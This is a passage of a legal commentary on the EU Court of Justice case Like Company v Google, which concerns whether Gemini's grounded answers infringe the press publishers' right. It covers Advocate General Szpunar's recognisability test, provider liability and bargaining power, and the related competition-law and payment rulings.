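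Many newspapers deliberately let Google's search crawler read their subscriber articles in full so that people can find them through search. If Google used the resulting copy to ground an answer in Gemini, it would not have circumvented the paywall. The publisher would have to argue that it admitted the crawler for search only. Szpunar's reasoning on implied consent supports that argument, because he accepts that a publisher may leave its site open merely to be found. Refusing the Google-Extended token would make the limit explicit, but would not create a technical barrier. The scope of the publisher's consent may therefore matter more to large newspapers than circumvention.

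A similar problem arises when a site publishes an article free of charge and moves it behind the paywall later. Szpunar's factor concerns how the chatbot reached the article, and Google may have copied it while the page was still open. If Google keeps using that copy after the page has closed, the publisher could say that the chatbot is now giving people access that the site refuses them. Google would reply that it didn't bypass any barrier to make the copy.

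Finally, the article may be available on someone else's website. If the publisher licensed a free reprint, a chatbot can lawfully reach it there. If a reader pasted a subscriber article into a public forum, the copy is unauthorised, but Szpunar's exclusion of plainly illegal sources does not clearly cover it, because a forum is not a pirate site. In *GS Media* (C-160/15), a 2016 case about links to leaked photographs, the Court presumed that people who post links for profit know if the rightholder did not authorise the publication, because it expects them to check. A publisher could ask the Court to apply the same presumption to the provider of a commercial chatbot. The provider would answer that it cannot check, within seconds, the origin of every page it fetches. Szpunar would probably not require it to, since he excludes only plainly illegal sources.

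### A free site with nothing to circumvent

Arguing that access was unlawful is unlikely to help Like Company. Its site has no paywall, so Gemini could reach the dolphin article as any reader could. Unless the site blocked bots between June 2023 and May 2024, the publisher cannot argue that Google bypassed a barrier. Adding one now would not change how Google obtained the articles during that period.

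A paywall would be a poor fit for a business that depends on visitor numbers. A bot block would suit it better, because readers could still see the pages and the advertisements. But blocking Google's bots could remove the site from search results, through which a local news site probably gets many of its readers. For the period covered by its claim, Like Company has to show that Gemini's answers reused the form of expression of its articles.

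## When does the chatbot's answer itself infringe, and who is responsible?

A chatbot's answer may infringe the press publishers' right even if the chatbot accessed the article lawfully. Szpunar asks whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He examines the Hungarian court's two questions about answers together, as the European Copyright Society had recommended, but he adds a condition for making an article available to the public and treats the provider's responsibility separately.

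### Why facts stay free

In Szpunar's view, the right exists to protect the investment in a press publication, without giving publishers a monopoly on the news. Recital 57 of the CDSM Directive supports him, since it excludes mere facts from the right. Without that exclusion, the first newspaper to report a fire could stop rival newspapers and chatbots from saying that the building had burned down.

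This leaves a large part of the investment unprotected. Investigative journalism is expensive mainly because reporters spend months finding things out, but on an open page the right covers only the text in which their findings appear.

The form of expression includes more than individual sentences. In *Infopaq*, the Court said that authors express their creativity through the choice, sequence and combination of words. For a news article, that plausibly includes how the journalist opens it, which details they select and how they arrange them.

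### Why paraphrase is not a defence by itself

Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, a chatbot's answer is not lawful just because it paraphrases an article. A language model can replace nearly every word of an article within seconds, so a right that covered only identical wording would offer little protection against a chatbot.

A purely factual summary also uses different words from the article, but it is lawful. A court therefore has to look at what remains of the article after rewording. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a technology lawyer interviewed for Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), thinks an answer infringes only when it follows the style and layout of the text so closely that it replaces the article. "Style" has to mean the composition of that particular article, because copyright does not protect a general manner of writing.

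The Court has used recognisability as a test before, in the leading case of *Pelham* (C-476/17), on which Szpunar advised it. Members of the band Kraftwerk objected to a song that looped about two seconds of one of their recordings. Szpunar proposed that a record producer could prohibit the use of any sample, however short. In 2019 the Court took a more lenient view, holding that even a very short sample is a partial reproduction unless the new song uses it in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear. The Court was balancing the producer's right against the freedom of the arts, and it reasoned that an unrecognisable sample would not prevent the producer from earning a satisfactory return on its investment.

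*Pelham* is a useful comparison because record producers and press publishers both have rights that protect an investment, but it supports Szpunar's treatment of paraphrase less than it might seem to. A record producer's right covers the recorded sounds, so a band that makes its own recording of the same tune does not infringe it. By analogy, a press publisher's right would cover the published words, and a chatbot that rewrote them all would not infringe it. Szpunar's approach makes more sense if the publisher's right resembles an author's copyright in this respect. The directive gives some support for that because it defines a press publication as a collection made up mainly of literary works, and a person can copy a literary work without repeating its exact words.

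*Mio/konektra* (C-580/23 and C-795/23), a 2025 judgment on copyright in furniture, is closer to Szpunar's test. The Court held that judges must ask whether the later product recognisably reuses creative elements of the earlier one, and that a similar overall impression is not decisive. *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* (Rosati, 2025) notes that the Court broadly endorsed Szpunar's opinion in that case too. Neither *Pelham* nor *Mio/konektra* required the copy to replace the original, so that part of his test for chatbots needs another justification.

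### Extracts, links and quotations

Article 15(1) excludes hyperlinks, so a chatbot may link to its sources without permission. But linking to an article does not make the text of the answer lawful, since the answer can still replace the article.

The exclusion for individual words and very short extracts matters most for chatbot answers, but it applies only to the publishers' right. Under *Infopaq*, a chatbot that repeats one striking sentence might therefore infringe the journalist's copyright without infringing the publisher's right.

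Recital 58 says that very short extracts might not undermine publishers' investments, but that courts should not interpret the exclusion for them in a way that makes the right ineffective. Italian law defines a very short extract as any portion that does not remove the need to consult the full article. Under French law, extracts undermine the right when they replace the publication or spare the reader from consulting it. These rules are close to Szpunar's test, although the Court is free to interpret the directive differently.

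A chatbot provider might also rely on the quotation exception in Article 5(3)(d) of the InfoSoc Directive, which applies to the publishers' right too. In *Pelham* the Court held that someone who quotes a work must intend to enter into a dialogue with it. An answer that compares how two newspapers described the same protest could satisfy that condition, but one that simply retells an article could not.

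### One news item, three answers

An invented example shows where the line might fall. Suppose a local news site publishes this 91-word item on an open page:

Ilona Varga has broken the ice around the Révfő ferry with the same dented shovel for 31 winters. She will put it away on Friday after the last crossing. The council voted 6–5 on Tuesday to replace the ferry, which lost €84,000 last year, with a bus around the bay. The bus will take 50 minutes, compared with nine by ferry. "They have counted the money," Varga said from the wheelhouse, "but nobody has counted the minutes." By dusk somebody had tied a black ribbon to the ticket booth.

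A user asks a chatbot what is happening to the ferry. It could give only the bare facts:

> Révfő's council voted 6–5 to close the town's ferry, which lost €84,000 last year. The last crossing is on Friday. A replacement bus will take 50 minutes, compared with nine by boat.

This answer should be lawful. It may well satisfy the user, who then never visits the site, but it takes nothing from the way the journalist told the story. Under Szpunar's test, an answer that replaces the article infringes only if it also recognisably reuses the article's expression.

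The chatbot could also paraphrase the item closely:

Ilona Varga has cleared ice from around the Révfő ferry with the same battered shovel for 31 winters. She will put it away on Friday after the last boat comes in. Councillors voted six to five to close the service, which lost €84,000 last year, and replace it with a bus round the bay that will take 50 minutes instead of nine. Varga complained that they had added up the money and forgotten the minutes. By evening a black ribbon was hanging from the ticket booth.

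The answer shares almost no exact phrases with the item, but it opens with the same image, follows the same order, keeps the contrast between money and minutes, and ends on the ribbon. Someone who had read the item would recognise it at once, and people who read the answer have little reason to open the page. This probably infringes under Szpunar's test. Google could argue that the shovel, the ribbon and Varga's complaint are all facts, and individually they are. But the publisher's case depends on their selection and arrangement, and a court might find that argument harder to accept for a plain council report that any reporter would have organised the same way.

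A near-verbatim answer is the simplest to assess:

> Ilona Varga has broken the ice around the Révfő ferry with the same dented shovel for 31 winters. She will hang it up on Friday after the last crossing. The council has voted 6–5 to close the service, which lost €84,000 last year. "They have counted the money," Varga said, "but nobody has counted the minutes." The council will run a bus around the bay instead.

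The chatbot's answer infringes because it repeats most of the item and is far too long to be a very short extract, even though it leaves out the ribbon and a few other details. If the chatbot had added only the journalist's 18-word opening sentence to the bare facts, the publisher would have a much weaker claim, though a court could still find that 18 words out of 91 are not "very short".

### Does the test confuse copying with lost readers?

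Courts usually decide whether someone has copied a work by comparing the two works. They consider the effect on the market later, when they apply an exception and the three-step test. Szpunar's phrase about no longer needing the original makes a market question part of the definition of the right, and critics on either side could object to this.

The phrase should not let publishers claim protection against competition, because the test also requires recognisable expression, as the example of the bare facts shows. At point 4 of his opinion, Szpunar warns that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of the consequences of AI. His test leaves one of those consequences, the loss of readers to purely factual answers, to other laws.

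Publishers have a better objection, which is that the test would give them less protection than the directive does. Suppose a chatbot copies 150 words exactly from a 3,000-word profile of a politician. Most people who enjoy the passage would still need the article to read the rest, so on a literal reading of the test the answer does not infringe. Yet 150 words are not a "very short extract" in any ordinary sense, and Article 15(1) does not say that publishers must tolerate longer ones.

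There is some precedent for considering economic harm when a right protects an investment. In *CV-Online Latvia* (C-762/19), a 2021 case about a search engine that indexed job advertisements, the Court held that copying a substantial part of a database infringes the database maker's right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in that case, has taken an economic view of the press publishers' right too. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* summarises his earlier opinion on Italian rules for payments to publishers, in which he distinguished the right from ordinary copyright and related rights and described its aim as securing publishers a fair share of the revenue that online services earn.

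These precedents make the substitution test defensible for paraphrases, where a court needs some way to separate a retelling from a report of the facts. They are less persuasive for passages copied word for word, because the directive already has an exclusion for very short extracts. The Court could keep Szpunar's test for paraphrases and apply that exclusion to verbatim copying.

Whatever the Court decides, judges will probably have to apply the test by comparing texts, since traffic figures rarely show why a particular person did not open an article. The opinion offers little data to help them. Schrepel finds that the opinion cites no measurement of traffic, prices or substitution for its claims about the market, apart from one disputed statistic about searches that end without a click.

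### When an answer makes the article available to the public

A chatbot can reproduce an article in an answer that only one person sees. But making the article available under Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive requires a public, which the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union defines as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. As the Court describes it, Advocate General Szpunar's solution is to ask whether the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to queries about that article, to an extent that replaces the original. If so, the chatbot as a rule infringes the making-available right.

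The reference to systematic reuse helps explain how private conversations can add up to a public. In *SGAE v Rafael Hoteles*, a 2006 case about television sets in hotel rooms, the Court counted successive guests in the same room, not just those staying at one time. Chatbot users are in a similar position if each person who asks about the Révfő ferry gets the close paraphrase. If one user in a thousand gets it and the rest get the bare facts, the publisher may have a claim for reproduction but probably not for making available.

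The formula doesn't specify how often counts as systematic. A publisher could collect evidence by asking the same question many times, from different accounts and in different words. It should not matter if few real users have asked about a minor local story, because the right covers making access possible, whether or not anyone uses it. The more serious difficulty is that prompts can influence the result. Twenty requests to retell an article in full detail show less about the chatbot's usual behaviour than twenty ordinary questions about the same subject.

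Szpunar then considers whether the chatbot uses "specific technical means" or addresses a "new public", only one of which is required. In *ITV Broadcasting v TVCatchup* (C-607/11), a company that streamed television broadcasts over the internet needed permission because it used a different technical means, even though its viewers were already entitled to watch the broadcasts on television. If the later communication uses the same means as the original, it needs permission only if it reaches a new public, which the links in *Svensson* did not.

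For free sites, Google says that its users could already read the articles. A website and a chatbot both use the internet, which the Court has treated as a single technical means in cases about links and frames, so it is not obvious that a chatbot uses a different one. Publishers have a better argument in *Renckhoff* (C-161/17). A pupil at a German school had copied a photograph of Córdoba from a freely accessible travel site, and the school had posted it on its own website. In 2018 the Court held that this reached a new public, because the photographer had consented to publication only for visitors to the travel site. Otherwise, a photographer who removed a picture from the original site could not end its availability elsewhere.

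Google could try to distinguish *Renckhoff* by arguing that a chatbot that fetches pages live cannot fetch an article after the publisher deletes it. Grounding resembles a link in that respect, but a link sends the reader to the publisher's page, whereas a close paraphrase gives the reader the article's substance on Google's page. A chatbot that uses a stored copy can also keep giving that substance after the publisher removes the article. Szpunar's conclusion that systematic reuse generally infringes the right implies that a publisher does not lose its claim by making an article free to read.

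### When the provider is responsible

Every answer responds to a user's request, and some users ask for the text of a particular article, so it is not obvious that the provider is responsible for any copying in the answer.

Szpunar proposes that the provider is responsible if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to adopt appropriate measures that counter them credibly and effectively.

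A service that promises customers the experience of reading a newspaper without visiting its website would fall under the business model route. A general chatbot is harder to classify. It makes more sense to ask whether the business depends on infringing uses, such as retelling articles closely or getting round paywalls. Grounding is inherent in Gemini's design, but if that were enough to make Google responsible, every provider of a grounded chatbot would be responsible too, and the question of safeguards would never arise.

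The safeguards route resembles the Court's 2021 judgment in *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18 and C-683/18). The Court held that a video platform can itself count as communicating users' illegal uploads to the public if it knows, or ought to know, that such uploads are a general problem and fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar also compares a chatbot provider's precautions with those of a careful operator.

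Publishers can fairly argue that this standard is too lenient on chatbot providers. YouTube's users choose and upload the videos, whereas Gemini finds the article, selects the passages and writes the answer. A newspaper that printed a rival's article would not escape liability by showing that its editors had a good system for preventing plagiarism. But a chatbot provider can't review each answer in advance, and the same model may produce a lawful summary in one answer and a close copy in another. Under the safeguards test, liability depends on what the provider did about that risk, and its system need not be perfect.

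Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not define appropriate measures. He suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with its source. Checking for identical word sequences would catch the near-verbatim ferry answer but miss the close paraphrase. Software that compares meaning would detect the paraphrase, but it might also flag the bare facts because they match parts of the article in meaning. Providers would also need to compare the selection and order of details, and even then the software would make mistakes.

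At point 238, Szpunar says that Google seems to have adopted appropriate measures. This helps Google because a provider with adequate safeguards is responsible only if the infringement is inherent in its business. Schrepel includes the remark among the market claims whose evidence he questions. It is also a tentative view on a question of fact for the Hungarian court. That court will need to know what measures Google had between June 2023 and May 2024, since safeguards introduced later would not help Google for that period.

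### Why the dolphin answer appears not to infringe

According to Rijo, Szpunar thinks Gemini's answer about the dolphins does not appear to meet the test. The invented details in the answer weaken Like Company's case because they are not in the article, so they cannot reuse its expression. The answer shares only facts with the article, such as the singer's plan.

The user would also still need the article to find out what it said, though they may not have known that. Someone who believed the description of the pool had no more reason to visit balatonkornyeke.hu than someone who received an accurate summary, and the site would have lost the same advertising revenue. The invented details therefore count against Like Company only if "need" is an objective standard. The result is slightly awkward, because an answer with invented details is less likely to infringe the publisher's right than an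 accurate one. But it is consistent with a right that protects an article's form of expression and leaves harm from false statements to other laws.

Like Company, by contrast, says that Gemini's answer was an extensive summary with excerpts from its article, and that it replaced the article and deprived the site of visits and advertising revenue, according to Rzeczpospolita. Szpunar leaves the final assessment to the Hungarian court, which could reach a different conclusion if the company can identify excerpts longer than the directive allows.

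The claim for making available needs more evidence than one answer, because one answer would not show that Gemini's answers systematically reused the article. Like Company would have to produce other answers from 2023 and 2024. It can't recreate them reliably by questioning Gemini today, because Google has replaced the models and may have changed the safeguards since then. Any records Google has kept of the original conversations would be better evidence.

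## Does the opinion give publishers real control over their articles?

Szpunar argues that his interpretation strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests at stake. EU courts must seek such a balance because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects publishers' intellectual property, Google's freedom to conduct a business and the public's freedom to receive information.

In points 233 to 235, the Advocate General argues that chatbot answers may help the press as well as harm it, whereas chatbots that get past access restrictions mostly harm it. Under his interpretation, publishers can block scraping by technical means and sue over answers that recognisably reuse their articles. According to point 235, as quoted by Schrepel, this leaves them in "a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", because chatbots need press publications to answer questions about the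 news accurately. On this view, publishers can sell their articles because they can withhold them.

At the hearing, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, said the case could determine whether publishers keep any real bargaining power when technology companies use journalism at scale, Courthouse News reported. Szpunar's answer is reassuring, but Schrepel, who writes about competition law, thinks the opinion doesn't support it.

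### Schrepel's audit of the opinion

Schrepel's count of 34 market premises, 18 of them unsourced, comes from an audit of 239 points of the opinion. The count includes only premises that Szpunar states in his own voice. A second coder reread all 239 points without seeing the first list, and the two lists were then reconciled.

The other 16 cite academic writing, earlier opinions of Advocates General, American court rulings, studies by EU bodies, press reports and company blogs. None cites a competition authority, although five have examined Google's dealings with press publishers since 2020. The opinion also does not mention the Digital Markets Act or Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position.

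The second reading makes the list more reliable, but the total still depends on what counts as a premise about the market. One listed premise, that copyright does not protect against competition as such, is a legal principle and needs no traffic data. Schrepel accepts that a premise can be correct without a source. He mainly objects that Szpunar first decides what the right covers and then describes the resulting market, whereas an economist would start by asking what each side can do if negotiations fail. The total of 18 therefore matters less than the single claim about bargaining strength.

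### What each side can do without a deal

Economists call a party's best alternative to a deal its outside option. A party is in a strong bargaining position if it would lose little without a deal and the other side would lose a lot. Schrepel complains that Szpunar never says what either side's outside option is.

According to Schrepel, a publisher that blocks the chatbot's bots risks disappearing from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. Szpunar recognises this risk when he rejects Google's implied consent argument. A chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another publisher's articles instead.

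This affects the price of a licence. Suppose a chatbot's answers cost a regional newspaper €50,000 a year in advertising, and refusing to let the chatbot use its articles would recover all of it. If refusal had no other cost, the newspaper would want at least €50,000 a year for a licence. But if refusal cost it €80,000 a year in search traffic, it would lose less by letting the chatbot use the articles for free.

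Now suppose the articles are worth €200,000 a year to the provider, but it could get €190,000 of that value from other news sites. It would pay at most €10,000 for a licence, so the two sides would not agree on a price even if the newspaper could refuse without losing search traffic. The newspaper could keep its articles out of the chatbot, but it would earn no licence fees. It might not recover the €50,000 either, because the chatbot could report the same facts from a rival's site and readers would still stay away.

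In point 235, the Advocate General therefore infers too quickly that publishers who can refuse the use of their articles can also charge for it. Chatbots depend on the press as a whole but rarely on a particular newspaper. Dozens of outlets cover a national election, for example. A local site may be the only source for a story about dolphins in Lake Balaton, but few people will ask about it, so a chatbot loses little by having no answer. Publishers with exclusive reporting that many people want have the most to sell. Smaller ones could gain bargaining power by negotiating together, as Danish publishers do through a joint organisation, although competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

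Schrepel's argument about search traffic is weaker for the Gemini app than for search engines' own AI features, because publishers can now use the Google-Extended token to refuse grounding in Gemini while staying in Google's search results. A publisher that refuses may still lose some readers, but probably far fewer than if it disappeared from Google Search. The argument about substitute sources applies fully to Gemini because it doesn't depend on how Google's crawlers work.

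### How Google and publishers responded

Google and the European Publishers Council, which represents large media companies, disagree about whether publishers have a real choice. Reuters reported both of their statements on the opinion.

A Google spokesperson said that the company's "extensive publisher controls" give rightholders a clear choice and let them opt out, and called the text and data mining exceptions vital for Europe's competitiveness. The spokesperson also said that Gemini learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs rather than replicating content, which describes training better than grounding.

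Angela Mills Wade, the council's executive director, said that publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights. She does not want Google to use its control over access to audiences as leverage to get content for its AI services. The council also wants a distinction between allowing a search engine to index an article and allowing a chatbot to write a substitute for it. Szpunar largely makes that distinction when he rejects implied consent, so the council's remaining concern is whether publishers can refuse without losing search visibility.

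Publishers also have trouble detecting infringements. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026), submitted in June, describes the EU framework as robust but lacking guardrails and effective enforcement. The trade association complains that publishers struggle to establish, let alone prove, that an AI company has taken in their content. Szpunar's test for answers leaves them with a similar difficulty, because chatbot conversations are private and a newspaper can sue over a close paraphrase only if it finds out about it.

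### A defence of the Advocate General

The best reply to Schrepel is that the scope of an intellectual property right and the market power of a particular company are separate problems. Szpunar's premise that copyright does not protect against competition as such supports this reply, as does his warning about how little intellectual property law can do about AI. The Hungarian court asked about the two copyright directives, not abuse of dominance, so it is unsurprising that he doesn't discuss Article 102.

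A broader right would also do little for a publisher that cannot risk using the right it already has. France was the first country to introduce the press publishers' right, in 2019. In response, Google announced that it would stop showing extracts and pictures from French news sites in its results unless the publishers let it do so for free. Most of them agreed, because they depended too much on search traffic to exercise their legal right to refuse.

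Extending the press publishers' right would also affect Google's rivals, because the right applies to every online service provider, including a start-up that runs a chatbot but no search engine. Such a company cannot threaten a newspaper with the loss of its search traffic, so Szpunar's description of publishers as strong is more plausible in that case. If the Court widened the right to make up for Google's position in search, the start-up would bear part of the burden.

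This defends Szpunar's interpretation better than it defends point 235. He says that publishers are strong, when he could have said that the balance is fair because other laws deal with unequal bargaining power. His claim is hard to reconcile with his July 2025 opinion on Italian rules about payments to publishers. SCL reports that in that opinion he saw mechanisms for supervised negotiation as a way to balance a market skewed in favour of platforms.

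The two opinions can be partly reconciled. The Italian case concerned Meta, which can run a social network without news and has blocked news in Canada since 2023. A chatbot that answers questions about current affairs depends much more on journalism. But again, it depends on the press as a whole, and Google is at least as strong in search as Meta is in social media.

### What competition authorities have done

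The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has gone furthest. In April 2020 it provisionally found that Google's response to the French law was likely an abuse of a dominant position, and ordered the company to negotiate with publishers in good faith. It noted that search engines supplied between 26 and 90 per cent of the redirected traffic to 32 press titles. Those figures are a much better measure of how a publisher would fare without a deal than anything in Szpunar's discussion of bargaining.

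The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying this order. In March 2024 it fined the company another €250 million for breaking commitments it had made to settle the case. The second decision also covered Bard, now called Gemini. Google had used publishers' content to train its model without telling them. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse Bard's use of their content without affecting how that content appeared in Google's other services.

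That finding concerned French publishers, but it is relevant to Like Company's case because the dolphin article appeared before Google introduced the token. The authority did not decide whether the press publishers' right covers the use of articles in an AI service, which is one of the questions the Court of Justice now has to answer.

Other authorities have been less severe. In December 2022, Germany's Bundeskartellamt closed a case about Google's news licensing programme, News Showcase, after Google changed terms that could have made it harder for publishers to enforce their rights. In 2023, Spain's CNMC opened a case on whether Google had imposed unfair conditions on publishers.

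In June 2026 a UK regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google announced the opt-out for publishers worldwide on the same day. A publisher in Hungary therefore has one of its main controls over AI answers because of a British regulator's order, not because of EU copyright law.

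These cases support Schrepel's view of publishers' position towards Google. They are weaker evidence about chatbots in general, because most concern search results and news licensing, where there is little doubt that Google is dominant.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google under Article 102 in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse this use without losing access to Google Search. *Like Company* is about a different product, the Gemini chatbot, which has its own opt-out. Schrepel describes the conduct in both cases as the same, and it does overlap, since all these products ground their answers in web pages.

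The Commission has since examined whether Google's new opt-out solves the problem. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked for their views on Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. As Stanciuc explains, publishers that opt out may lose visibility in the part of the results page that people see first, but if they don't opt out, they let Google use their reporting in summaries that may satisfy readers without a click.

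French publishers have continued to press both French and EU regulators to act. In August a press trade association asked the Autorité de la concurrence to make Google pay for using news in AI Overviews (Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). At the end of October a coalition of French publishers complained to the Commission about both AI Overviews and AI Mode (Burnod (2026), in *Google AI Overview*). The coalition's five groups added evidence from the French launch on 22 July, and the Commission can fine Google up to 10 per cent of its global annual revenue (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

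The Commission was still investigating when the French groups complained, and it may not find an abuse. If it does, it could require Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its answers on fair terms. This could cover even answers made up of facts from an open page, which publishers cannot control through copyright under Szpunar's test, because an abuse of dominance does not depend on whether Google copied a form of expression.

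### Payment under the Meta judgment and the Streamz opinion

National legislation can also strengthen publishers' position. In *Meta Platforms Ireland (Fair Compensation)* (C-797/23), Meta challenged an Italian law that requires online services to negotiate payments with press publishers. The services must supply the data needed to calculate the payment, and they may not reduce the visibility of a publisher's content in search results during the talks. If the parties can't agree, AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, can set the amount.

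On 12 May 2026 the Court held that EU law allows such rules, subject to checks by the Italian court. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) sets three conditions. Any payment must be for permission to reproduce the publications or make them available to the public. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or give it without charge. A service that does not use the publications must not have to pay.

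The Court's reasoning is in tension with point 235. It found that publishers are in "a weaker negotiating position" when the parties set the payment, because only the services know how much revenue they earn or expect from using the articles. It also accepted that the rule on visibility prevents services from putting pressure on publishers, which is close to Schrepel's concern about search traffic. The Court reached this view six months before Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company*.

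Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* suggests that the judgment could lead to further mechanisms where bargaining power is unequal. In a statement in CEPIC's *epc welcomes landmark cjeu ruling protecting publishers rights against tech giants*, the European Publishers Council says that platforms must now hand over the data and may not limit visibility during negotiations. This overstates the ruling. The Court only allowed member states to impose these duties, so a publisher benefits only if its own country has such a law.

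On 19 November 2026, Szpunar applied the judgment to *Streamz and Others* (C-663/24), a challenge to a Belgian law by subsidiaries of Google, Meta, Spotify and several other companies. The CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026) reports that he would allow a state to have an administrative authority supervise negotiations between publishers and online services. The services would have to disclose only the information needed to work out a payment, and publishers would have to keep it confidential. Both sides would have to remain free not to sign a contract.

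Even a free news site could join such negotiations, because Szpunar treats a service's reuse of an article already online as an "autonomous act" that needs the publisher's permission.

The Belgian opinion is more realistic about bargaining than point 235, since publishers already in a strong bargaining position would have little need for a supervised procedure. But neither it nor the Meta judgment makes up for the limits of the right. Payment has to be in return for permission, so a state could not use this kind of scheme to charge for an answer that needs no permission. If the Court adopts Szpunar's test in *Like Company*, a state could make a chatbot provider negotiate over close paraphrases of open articles, but not over answers that report only their facts, even though publishers may lose just as many readers to those answers.
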